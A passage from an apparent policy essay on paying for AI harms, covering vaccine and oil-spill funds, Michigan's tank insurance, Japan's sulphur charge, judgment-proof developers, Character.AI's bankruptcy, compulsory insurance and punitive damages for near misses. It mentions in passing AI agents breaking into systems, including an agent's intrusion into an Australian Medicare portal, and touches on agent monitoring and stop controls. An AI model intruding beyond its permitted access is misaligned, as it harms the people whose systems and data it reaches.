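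Recent disputes over the table show how much power such a fund gives whoever writes its list. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a critic of vaccines, wants the programme to cover more injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) reports that Andrew Downing, one of his senior advisers, said in September 2025 that a team was looking for the best way to "capture" autism cases. The programme had already examined thousands of autism claims and found no credible evidence that vaccines were the cause. In May 2026 public health scholars opposed a petition to add hundreds of injuries to the table because, according to George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026), the petition's evidence fell far short of justifying the change.

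Adding autism to the list of compensated vaccine injuries would quickly bankrupt the vaccine injury fund. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for about 12,000 awards of the average size so far. About 3 percent of American children have an autism diagnosis, or more than 100,000 from each year's births. To keep the fund solvent, Congress would have to raise the vaccine tax enormously, and manufacturers would be paying for harm they had not caused. Making an AI developer pay for every hacker's attack would likewise charge it for harm it had not caused.

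Officials could also shrink the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* notes that both the compensation and the liability shield depend on the table. If officials removed a vaccine from the table, its manufacturer would face ordinary lawsuits again, and people claiming injury would have to prove causation in court. The administration tried to narrow the recommendations for childhood vaccines, but a federal court paused the new schedule on 16 March 2026.

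Covid vaccines fall under a separate, taxpayer-funded federal programme for emergencies, which has no injury table for them. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 Covid vaccine claims and found only 95 eligible. Officials now plan to write a Covid injury table, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. A fund helps few people if it keeps a demanding test of causation, and taxpayer funding gives manufacturers no incentive to prevent harm.

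### What happened when Michigan closed its fund

The best evidence on flat levies comes from petrol stations. Their underground fuel tanks corrode and leak into drinking water, and in the late 1980s the US government required tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to cover the owners. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and most of the funds' money came from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon.

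By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether the price of cover affected leaks.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One major insurer charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 percent to the premium. Over 30 years, the premium savings from a double-walled tank were worth more than $5,300, while the tank cost only about $3,000 more. Another insurer refused to cover a 1975 system of bare steel tanks.

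After the switch, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent relative to the two neighbouring states. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Owners prevented leaks mainly by closing or replacing old tanks, so risk-rated premiums affected both care and the level of activity.

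Michigan is only one state, and something else there could explain part of the fall. But the states compared had similar climates and funds, and Michigan left its scheme because the money ran out, not because its tanks were getting safer. A study at the time predicted thousands more claims. Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because inspectors checked the soil whenever an owner removed a tank, buyers tested sites before purchase, and the fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day.

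The state funds could have refused to pay owners who broke the safety rules, but they rarely did. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency explained that owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and that withholding it would have delayed the clean-up. An AI fund would face the same pressure if a careless developer's victims needed money at once. It could avoid this pressure by paying the victims and charging the developer separately.

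### Sulphur charges in Japan

Japan tied its levy to pollution. By the early 1970s, smoke from factories and power plants had given many people in its industrial towns asthma and bronchitis, but nobody could tell whose smoke had made a particular patient ill. A 1973 law compensated these patients for medical expenses and lost earnings without requiring a trial. *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage* (2011) describes how the government designated polluted areas and the diseases associated with them, and how a council of medical, legal and other experts certified the patients. A certified asthma patient did not have to show that smoke, rather than an allergy, had caused the illness.

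Most of the money for air pollution victims came from a charge on each unit of sulphur oxides that a factory emitted, so a factory that cut its emissions paid less. A vehicle tax covered some of the rest. For diseases with a known source, such as mercury poisoning, the responsible company had to pay directly.

Sulphur pollution fell sharply in the 1970s, mainly because of strict legal limits. The charge probably mattered more in the 1980s, when factories cut emissions below those limits, especially in the designated areas. But Japan was also saving energy and moving away from heavy industry, so the charge was not the only cause of those cuts.

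The sulphur charge was an imperfect price for harm because its purpose was to cover the patients' costs, and someone who fell ill in 1970 might still need treatment in 1985. If emissions halved while those costs stayed the same, the charge per unit had to double, even though a unit of sulphur did no more damage than before. The rising rate strengthened the incentive to cut emissions, but that incentive could easily have become too strong or stayed too weak.

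Even a levy that varies with risk may not lead to new safety technology. Ito, Matsuno and colleagues (2010), in *The impacts of the SOx charge and related policy instruments*, used interviews and patent data from Japan and found that the charge and related policies helped existing technology spread but did almost nothing to encourage new technology. A levy on AI developers might similarly lead them to adopt known precautions, such as better monitoring of agents, without leading them to solve open safety problems.

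The sulphur charge also did not cover all pollution. Vehicle exhaust became a bigger part of the problem, but the vehicle tax did not depend on emissions. In 1988 the government stopped certifying new air pollution patients, although those already certified still receive benefits. *Reevaluating Role of Tort Liability System in Japan* (2020) argues that the scheme does not work well for environmental pollution and that lawsuits have had to make up for its limits.

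### Oil from an unknown ship

A tanker owner is strictly liable for an oil spill under an international treaty, but only up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay victims beyond that limit, up to a higher ceiling. Companies that import more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the Funds with a charge on each tonne. The rate doesn't depend on how well maintained the ships they hire are.

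When the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, the owner's liability was limited to about €22.8 million, and the Funds made about another €149 million available. Like the cap on a reactor operator's liability, the limit gives the owner no incentive to prevent damage beyond that amount.

The Funds can compensate victims of oil pollution even if nobody knows which tanker caused it, as long as the victims show that the pollution caused their loss and that the oil came from a tanker. The same rule would help victims of scam emails who could show that an AI model wrote the emails but not which model.

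The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund also draws on a flat tax, which was 9 cents a barrel in 2025. Unlike a pure flat levy, the scheme expects the spiller to pay first. Victims can turn to the fund if the spiller is unknown or has not paid within 90 days, and the government can then recover the money from the spiller. The law caps the spiller's liability, but the cap disappears if the spiller was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, so firms have a reason to take care even against spills whose damage would far exceed the cap.

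Researchers cannot tell from the safety record how much these designs matter. Tanker spills of more than seven tonnes fell from about 79 a year worldwide in the 1970s to about six a year in the 2010s, but over the same period governments also required double hulls and inspected more ships in port. These measures applied to tankers almost everywhere, so there is no unaffected group of ships for comparison.

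### Workers and drivers

Workers' compensation and no-fault car insurance cover far more accidents than any of these funds. Both pay regardless of who was careless, but they seem to have had opposite effects on safety.

Under workers' compensation, an injured employee is paid without proving that the employer was at fault, and in exchange generally gives up the right to sue the employer for negligence. The employee still has to show that the injury arose from work. A large employer's premium depends partly on its own past claims, while small employers mostly pay an average rate for their industry.

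Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, compared American workplace death rates with the level of compensation benefits, using data from 1982. Generous benefits could make workers less careful, but they also raise employers' premiums and so make accidents more expensive for them. The effect on employers was stronger. Viscusi and Moore estimated that the rate of fatal accidents would have been more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. That figure is an extrapolation, because every state had a scheme by then, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

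Under no-fault car insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and the law limits lawsuits against the driver who caused the accident. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that limiting drivers' liability in this way increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent.

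Two earlier studies found more deaths under no-fault laws, one found fewer, and two found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia argue that these studies mixed the effects of two changes, because states that adopted no-fault rules had usually made insurance compulsory at the same time. They separated the effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. They also found no sign that a recent rise in deaths had prompted states to change their laws. States could still have differed in ways that the data did not capture.

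Their other main result is a warning about risk-rated insurance. When compulsory insurance laws led more drivers to buy cover, traffic deaths rose by about 2 percent for each one-point fall in the percentage of drivers without insurance. Car insurers charge more after an accident, yet drivers who had insurance seem to have taken less care than they would have without it. *On the Road Again* similarly found that states requiring larger insurance policies had more traffic deaths between 1982 and 2006. A premium can reward care only as far as the insurer can observe it, and nobody was watching these drivers on the road, whereas an inspector can see what a fuel tank is made of.

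### Who has proposed a fund for AI?

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to pay for damage that insurance did not cover. Makers, owners and users who contributed to the fund might have their liability limited in return. Parliament left open whether they would pay once, when a robot went on the market, or regularly over its lifetime. It did not link payments to the robot's safety record, so the plan resembled the vaccine programme more than Michigan's private insurance.

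By October 2020 the Parliament had become more cautious about funds. It asked the European Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to buy insurance. It opposed a publicly financed EU scheme to fill gaps in that insurance and would have reserved special funds for exceptional cases, such as a disaster costing far more than the proposed limits on damages, or harm from a dangerous system that officials had not yet classified as high-risk. The proposal did not become law. The EU's 2024 product liability directive permits compensation schemes but does not require them.

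Two AI levies proposed in 2026 would not pay the victims of a cyberattack or charge careful companies less than careless ones. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in the US House of Representatives that would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the pieces of text that models process, if AI caused mass unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax under which companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI would give half of their equity to the government, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*.

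Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a bargain much like the vaccine programme's. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that companies selling AI models in Europe would pay a share of their revenue into a fund for culture and, in return, would not be liable for training on material that anyone can find online. If developers struck the same bargain over accidents, they would pay a flat levy and be protected from liability, without the licensing system that keeps vaccines safe.

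### What could an AI levy measure?

A levy could be based on the computing power used for training, because more of it usually produces a more capable model and a large data centre is hard to hide. But two developers that used equal amounts would pay the same even if only one tested its model thoroughly. Safety tests also need computing power, so the levy would make them more expensive. Exempting safety work would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work. Developers could also reduce the levy by training more efficiently, without making the model any less dangerous, or avoid it by training in a country that had no levy.

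A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI development by taxing training data, argued that taxing equal inputs equally could undercharge the leading company, since the first to train a model at a new level of ability may add much more danger than those that follow. By contrast, a carbon tax works because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times as much damage as one.

A tax on revenue could use the accounts that companies already keep. But it would miss a developer that gave away a dangerous model, and a large company could record its AI income as sales of search or office software. It would also tax a company's safest and riskiest products at the same rate. A threshold such as the $200 million in the Sanders bill would encourage companies to split up or to delay income. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* shows that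 governments are struggling with these definitions even when they only want to raise money. Taxing tokens would be no better, because the developer decides how much text counts as one token.

A levy based on past incidents comes closer to measuring harm. Private tank insurers used one, and a similar levy on AI developers would give them a reason to prevent break-ins like those of 2026. But disasters are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year would still have a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99 percent for a developer ten times safer. Smaller incidents happen more often and would give the fund more evidence, if the developers that cause them are also the ones likely to cause large ones. That is plausible for hacking but uncertain for an AI-assisted biological attack.

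Developers could also improve their record by not reporting incidents. OpenAI had recorded its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal about four weeks before it told the agency. Tank owners were less able to hide leaks, because fuel stays in the soil, where an inspector can find it. An AI fund would need ways to discourage concealment, such as random checks of logs, fines for late reports and a much smaller levy increase for incidents that the developer reported itself.

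Reports of harm can increase without any increase in harm. In October 2026 the US health department announced that it would pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The number of reports will probably rise even if vaccines are as safe as before. A fund that counted AI incidents would have the same trouble comparing a developer that searched hard for incidents with one that did not.

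An audit score can reward precautions before anything goes wrong, but it can also reward the appearance of precautions. In the running example, suppose the levy is $100 million for a developer with no precautions and $50 million for one that spends $20 million on care. The careful developer pays $70 million in total. If $5 million of paperwork can earn the same score, a careless developer pays only $55 million, and the risk stays at 10 percent. To make real care cheaper, auditors would have to catch more than 30 percent of the developers that fake it and charge them the full levy.

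A developer could also prepare its model for the particular tests that auditors use, submit a safer version than the one it sells, or pick a lenient auditor. An auditor hired by the fund would have less reason to be lenient than one paid by the developer. A private insurer would have still more reason to be strict, because it loses money when it underestimates a risk.

Audits would work best for precautions that are easy to check and hard to fake, the AI equivalents of a double-walled tank. Auditors could check whether a hacking test is connected to the internet, whether the developer keeps complete logs of its agents, and whether staff can stop an agent when a monitor raises an alarm. It would be much harder to score how well a model follows its users' intentions. The tank study had data on about 236,000 tanks, many of which had leaked. There are only a handful of frontier developers and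 a few years of incidents, so nobody could calculate an AI developer's premium with similar confidence.

One way around the shortage of evidence is to give developers a financial reason to supply it. In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, Vincent (2026) proposes a tax that AI companies would pay by default but could reduce or avoid by showing how much their models' abilities depend on the data used to train them. An accident fund could work the same way. It would charge every developer the rate for a careless one, and lower the rate for those that opened their logs, test results and incident records to inspectors. A developer with something to hide could still pay the full rate, but the fund would then have more money for its victims.

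The fund could also trace harm to a particular model. Someone who loses $2,000 to a scam email has no way to search several companies' records for the model that wrote it. A fund with legal power to demand searches could have each developer check its records for the email, then bill the developer whose model wrote it. Repeating this across thousands of claims would also show which models criminals used most. The searches would raise privacy concerns, and scammers could defeat some of them by rewriting the text. Searches would not work for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. Compensation for harm from those models would have to come from the general levy, and if that levy depended on revenue, a developer that gave its model away would contribute nothing.

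## What if the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

So far, the developer in the running example could pay the $1,000 million that an attack through its model would cost. A startup might have only a tiny fraction of that. A firm that cannot pay the damages it owes is called judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Looser rules on causation make more firms liable for more harm, but they do not increase what those firms can pay.

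### How much a developer must own

Suppose the cause of an attack is known and the developer owns less than 1,000 (all figures are again in millions of dollars). If it is held liable for an attack, it loses everything it owns and the victims bear the rest of the harm. Under strict liability, spending 20 on care cuts the yearly chance of that loss from 10 percent to 5 percent, which saves the developer 5 percent of its assets on average. It will spend the 20 only if it owns more than 400. Under negligence, a developer that spends 20 owes nothing, so care saves it 10 percent of its assets on average, and it will spend the 20 if it owns more than 200.

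| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Developer's total cost | Care under negligence | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 300 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 600 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 20 |

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out the general problem. A developer that owns between 200 and 400 takes better care under negligence than under strict liability, provided that courts set due care correctly and victims can prove a breach. But negligence can still give the worse result. Under strict liability, a developer with 300 would drop a project worth 25 because its expected damages are 30. Under negligence, it would spend 20 on care and go ahead, although the project costs society 70.

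The economist T. Randolph Beard found, however, that care is slightly cheaper for a nearly insolvent firm, because the money it spends on care is money its victims could otherwise have collected (discussed in Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). In the example, this lowers the threshold for strict liability from 400 to 380. The effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

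Making a developer pay for harm from other sources uses up its assets sooner. Suppose a developer owns 500, and a presumption of causation forces it to pay 150 for frauds that criminals committed without its model. That leaves 350, which is below the threshold of 400 for spending on care, so it stops. The prospect of such claims has a similar effect. If one attack of unknown origin would bankrupt the developer, and hackers using no AI carry one out in one year out of ten, care can't save the developer from bankruptcy in those years. If attacks with and without its model can happen in the same year, the threshold rises to about 444. If the hackers using no AI attack in half of all years, it rises to 800.

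Proportional liability has the opposite effect because it divides a large loss into smaller payments. If the other hackers attack in one year out of ten, a careful developer would owe a third of each loss, or 333. It would take care if it owned more than 350, and it would then pay the full expected cost of its own model's attacks. If every attack were traceable, it would need 1,000 to pay that full cost. But victims collect only a third of their losses, since the other hackers rarely pay.

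The largest AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $1,000 million attack would not bankrupt them. But if every figure in the example were a thousand times larger, strict liability would make a developer spend $20 billion on care only if it had more than $400 billion. Harm on that scale is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid to the United States.

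### What firms do when they cannot lose more

The evidence from hazardous industries mostly supports the theory. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, when lawsuits over slow-developing occupational diseases were becoming a serious threat. They estimated that firms' efforts to avoid this liability increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20 percent. They didn't measure illness, so the study doesn't show that workers got sicker. In states with strict liability, toxic accidents shifted towards small plants, which also supports the theory.

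Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers is stronger evidence, because it shows what happened when a state made it harder for firms to leave damage unpaid for. Texas began to require producers to obtain a bond, under which an insurer pays for environmental damage if the producer does not. The state phased in the requirement across firms in a nearly random order. About 6 percent of producers left the market almost at once, mostly small ones with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent. Water contamination and other environmental problems fell sharply.

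A large company can also become judgment-proof on purpose by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable under Superfund for their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling with subsidiaries whose parents did not. Toxic emissions from the first group rose by 5 to 9 percent, mainly because those subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. An AI company could similarly release its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law let victims collect from the parent, as Brazilian environmental law often does.

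### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters, shows how little money an AI company may have left for its victims. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that its two founders and dozens of staff moved to Google in September 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Weeks later Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, and early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

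Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Its debts exceeded $50 million. At an auction in December, one bidder offered more than $32 million for the app and its models, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, as the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the offer for the app is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids total about a twentieth of the company's 2023 value. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

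Lawsuits and state investigations are still pending. The company, which lists more than 200 creditors, is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people with claims against the company will generally have to share whatever the sale leaves with other creditors, and the app will continue under an owner that owes them nothing.

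Lawsuits were not the main cause of Character.AI's collapse. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Those figures come from the chief executive's court declaration, which 404 Media reported, and are repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company itself listed its high operating costs ahead of possible litigation costs and dealings with regulators. Its collapse is therefore poor evidence that liability destroys AI companies, but better evidence that a developer can run out of money for other reasons and leave victims unpaid.

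The threat of damages seems to have changed the product while the company was still trading. In October 2025, amid mounting lawsuits, it announced a ban on open-ended conversations for users under 18 (Fortune, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating chatbots' effects on children, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. By the time of the auction, the company had much less to lose. A company with $52 million that could cause $1 billion of harm would reduce its expected loss by only $2.6 million if it halved a 10 percent risk, so it would not pay for any precaution that cost more.

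Much of a young AI company's value lies in its founders and staff, who can leave before anyone wins a judgment against it. Google hired Character.AI's founders without buying the company, so the company kept its liabilities. Garcia therefore had to sue Google for its own alleged part in the harm. Joint and several liability for everyone who profits from a model would make such deals less useful for avoiding claims, but it would also make companies more reluctant to help a failing developer.

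Bankruptcy can also stop a case before a court decides it. In May 2026 a New York judge paused a suit by voice actors who accused Lovo, an AI voice generator, of training on their voices without proper permission. Lovo had filed for bankruptcy with about $245,000 in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The judge had been due to hear the company's motion to dismiss less than three weeks later.

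### Compulsory insurance

Suppose the law requires a developer that can pay only 100 to buy insurance for the full 1,000. An insurer that can see the developer's precautions would charge 100 a year for no care, 50 for care costing 20, and 30 for care costing 60. Including the cost of care, the developer's total is 100, 70 or 90, the same as the cost to society. It therefore spends 20 on care and drops projects worth less than 70. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is ten times safer than it is would face the same premiums, so its decisions would be based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

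If the insurer cannot see the precautions, the premium works like a flat levy, and the developer spends nothing on care. Insurers often deal with this by making the customer pay the first part of each loss. In the example, that part would have to exceed 400 to motivate care, but the developer has only 100. So whether an insurance mandate makes the smallest firms more careful depends almost entirely on what insurers can observe.

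A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. A developer with more than 400 would take care under strict liability without any inspection. Trout notes that economic theory tends to favour asset requirements if firms mainly control how likely an accident is, and insurance if they mainly control how bad it is. But an asset requirement would exclude a startup with assets of 100 and a project worth 200, even though the project would benefit society by 130.

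In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout describes two opposing effects of insurance. It weakens customers' incentive to be careful, because someone else pays, but it also gives the insurer a reason to inspect them, reward precautions and pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger. This fits the results for fuel tanks, where premiums tracked visible risks and leaks fell, and for cars, where wider coverage led to more deaths.

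Trout expects insurers to help least when accidents hurt a firm's own customers, because fear of losing sales already makes the firm careful. Insurers can help most with large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders, where managers are most likely to be overconfident and market pressure is weakest. Competition between insurers can weaken this effect. Some have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged policyholders to treat safety checks as a formality or hide information. Cooperation has worked better. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

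For frontier AI, Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The law would also bar a developer from using only an insurer it owned, since the risk would stay within the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

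The mutual insurer is the weak point. It would have only a handful of members, so one catastrophe could exhaust its funds, and those members would be rivals. American nuclear utilities could let each other's engineers inspect their plants because they were not competing for customers. An AI developer might refuse to show its safety tests to an insurer owned by its competitors, or insist that the insurer hire staff who would keep each member's secrets from the others.

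In the 2024 paper on the lessons of nuclear power, Trout also proposed capping developers' liability. They would be strictly and exclusively liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves, and insurance would cover the gap. Trout doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. On this view, it would only make them scale back their activity, and without a cap premiums would be prohibitive.

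If the example is scaled up a thousandfold, with a $200 billion cap on a $1 trillion disaster, halving a 10 percent risk would cut the premium from $20 billion to $10 billion. Halving the risk would cost $20 billion, so the developer would not do it, even though it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. The cap avoids weakening the developer's care only if no such precautions exist, and even then it would encourage too much activity.

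### What insurers will cover

Nobody has yet shown that insurers would sell that much cover. Weil told Filan in their 2024 interview that existing policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, a twentieth of the figure Trout discusses. In October 2025, Friedman still described commercial insurance for AI catastrophes as something that might become available.

Ordinary insurers were becoming more cautious in late 2025. The Financial Times reported in October that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a third of the harm from one attack in the running example. In November the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no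 immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

Other firms saw a market, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began to offer cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses that businesses suffer when an AI tool, such as a customer-service chatbot, makes mistakes or stops performing as it should. These are mostly small accidents that affect a product's own customers, the kind for which Trout expects insurance to improve safety least. The exclusions may matter more to businesses that use AI than to its developers. But a hospital that cannot insure its AI agent has a reason to demand that the developer accept the risk in their contract, and the developer might then make the agent safer to win the sale.

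If the law required catastrophe insurance and no insurer offered it, the requirement would act as a ban. Weil accepts that outcome for a company that cannot persuade any insurer its model is safe enough. But an insurer might also refuse because it has no data, or because one loss could bankrupt it, and a refusal for either reason is little evidence that the model is dangerous. Trout would have the government insure the part of the risk that private companies cannot. The government would have to set a price, and if it charged too little, it would subsidise the riskiest developers.

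### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that if damages from an AI catastrophe exceed what the responsible developer can pay, every other frontier developer should owe a share of the remainder in proportion to its own riskiness. A formula might estimate that riskiness from the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal is based on American state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the unpaid claims of an insurer that fails.

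Suppose five developers each have assets of 300, and one of them causes an attack that does 1,000 in harm. It pays 300 and goes bankrupt, and the other four pay 175 each. The victims recover the full 1,000, instead of the 300 they would have recovered from the responsible developer alone. That developer's incentive to take care does not change, because it still cannot lose more than 300. Taking care would cost it 20 and reduce its expected liability by only 15.

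The incentive comes from the developer's rivals. Each of them would save 8.75 a year if the developer took care, so any one of them would gain by paying the missing 5. This is far better than the arrangement among American reactor owners, but only because there are fewer firms. Each reactor's share of another's accident is too small to matter much. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, audit one another and share tools for keeping AI systems under control, and would give them an antitrust exemption to do so.

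Such bargains work only if a rival can check that the developer takes the precaution. They also give a developer that could afford the precaution a reason to skip it and wait for someone else to pay. Friedman's formula, like a levy on computing power, would not reward care, so it should at least take audits and incidents into account.

Friedman's main protection against recklessness is that the responsible firm must run out of money before anyone else pays. But Friedman would consider exceptions, for example if the firm were close to a major safety breakthrough and its staff and technology might go to less careful owners if it failed. Any leading developer could make that claim about itself. Friedman also suggests lending the firm the money and making it repay its rivals over time. This would preserve more of the firm's incentive to be careful than forgiving the debt.

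For the rivals, this is pure liability without causation, since they pay because they belong to the industry. The victim's burden of proof does not change, because a court must still hold one developer liable first. The rule would therefore not help victims of untraceable scams, and Friedman acknowledges that it would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

Holding several companies liable also adds less money than it seems to. Five companies of similar size can pay about five times as much as one, which would help after a $1 trillion disaster but make little difference after a $16 trillion one. Their ability to pay might also shrink after a catastrophe, because investors would probably sell shares in every AI company.

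### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for catastrophes in advance. Suppose a developer has 1,000 in assets, and its model can cause either a break-in that does 10 in harm or a disaster that does 100,000. Without precautions, the yearly chance is 20 percent for a break-in and 0.1 percent for a disaster, and spending 20 a year on precautions halves both. The disaster's expected harm is 100 a year, so halving it is well worth the cost. But the developer can lose only 1,000 in a disaster, so precautions would cut its own expected losses from both harms by only 1.5 a year, and it spends nothing.

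Weil would spread the expected harm of the disaster over the break-ins. Dividing 100 a year by 0.2 break-ins a year gives 500 in punitive damages for each break-in, on top of 10 in compensation. Care would now cut the developer's expected payments from 103 to 51.5, so it would spend the 20 on care. The developer can pay a bill of 510, but not one of 100,000.

The method fails if small incidents are rare. If the model caused a break-in only once in a hundred years, punitive damages would have to be 10,000 per break-in, which the developer could not pay. Taking care would save it about 5.5, so it would again spend nothing on care. Weil's own example has the same problem. It gives a system one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity, for a total of 8,100 expected deaths. Filan mentions that American regulators value a life at $10 million,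 which would put the damages at $81 billion. Unless that amount were spread over many small incidents, the award could itself bankrupt a developer.

Almost all of that sum comes from the extinction risk, the number experts dispute most. If a jury thought the chance was one in 100,000, the award would be about ten times larger. Weil replies that juries' estimates only need to be unbiased on average, because developers' incentives depend on the payment they expect when they decide whether to release a model. Juries would hear experts from both sides on what the developer should have known about its system when it made that decision. This reply is convincing if there are many cases, but a developer facing one enormous award would care a great deal about the jury's error and might spend more on lawyers and expert witnesses than on safety.

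A developer might also prevent the small harm but not the large one. In the example, a filter costing 5 that stopped only break-ins would save the developer 102 a year in damages and do nothing to prevent the disaster. Weil would therefore make the award depend on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large one. Courts would need the developer's evidence to judge that connection.

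American law does not currently allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless, or strictly liable without carelessness, would not owe them. The Constitution also limits how large they can be compared with the harm done. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 50 times. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness but could not lift the constitutional limit. It might avoid that limit by calling the payment a civil penalty for creating a risk, which would make it a form of regulation.

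Weil also has to decide which harms count as impossible to compensate. The original article set the threshold at $1 trillion, but Weil told Filan that courts should start with a much lower figure and let developers prove they could insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay punitive damages only for the risk of harm beyond that. This would reward developers for finding insurance without requiring it.

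### When nobody can sue

Compulsory insurance and shared liability do not give developers an incentive to prevent a catastrophe that destroys the courts or kills everyone. An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, so the premium leaves out a catastrophe the insurer would not survive. Rival developers have no reason to pay for precautions to avoid liability that nobody could enforce. The people who run a developer have some incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them too, but Weil points out that they would not weigh their own deaths as heavily as they should weigh the deaths of eight billion people.

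Only Weil's punitive damages would make a developer pay for the risk of harm too large for it to compensate, and only if smaller accidents of the same kind happen first and courts hear those cases in time. Hacking agents may well cause such accidents, but a model that helped someone make a new pathogen might not, and a lawsuit over a leaked customer database would reveal little about that danger. Liability cannot make developers pay for a risk that no smaller accident has revealed, however loosely the law treats causation. A government would have to act before the model's release, by refusing a licence or charging the developer for the risk.

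## Would developers study their models' risks or avoid finding out?

A developer can guard only against dangers it knows about, and often nobody else can look for them. If victims must prove that a model could have caused their harm, their best evidence is often the developer's own safety tests, and they have little to show a court if the developer never ran any.

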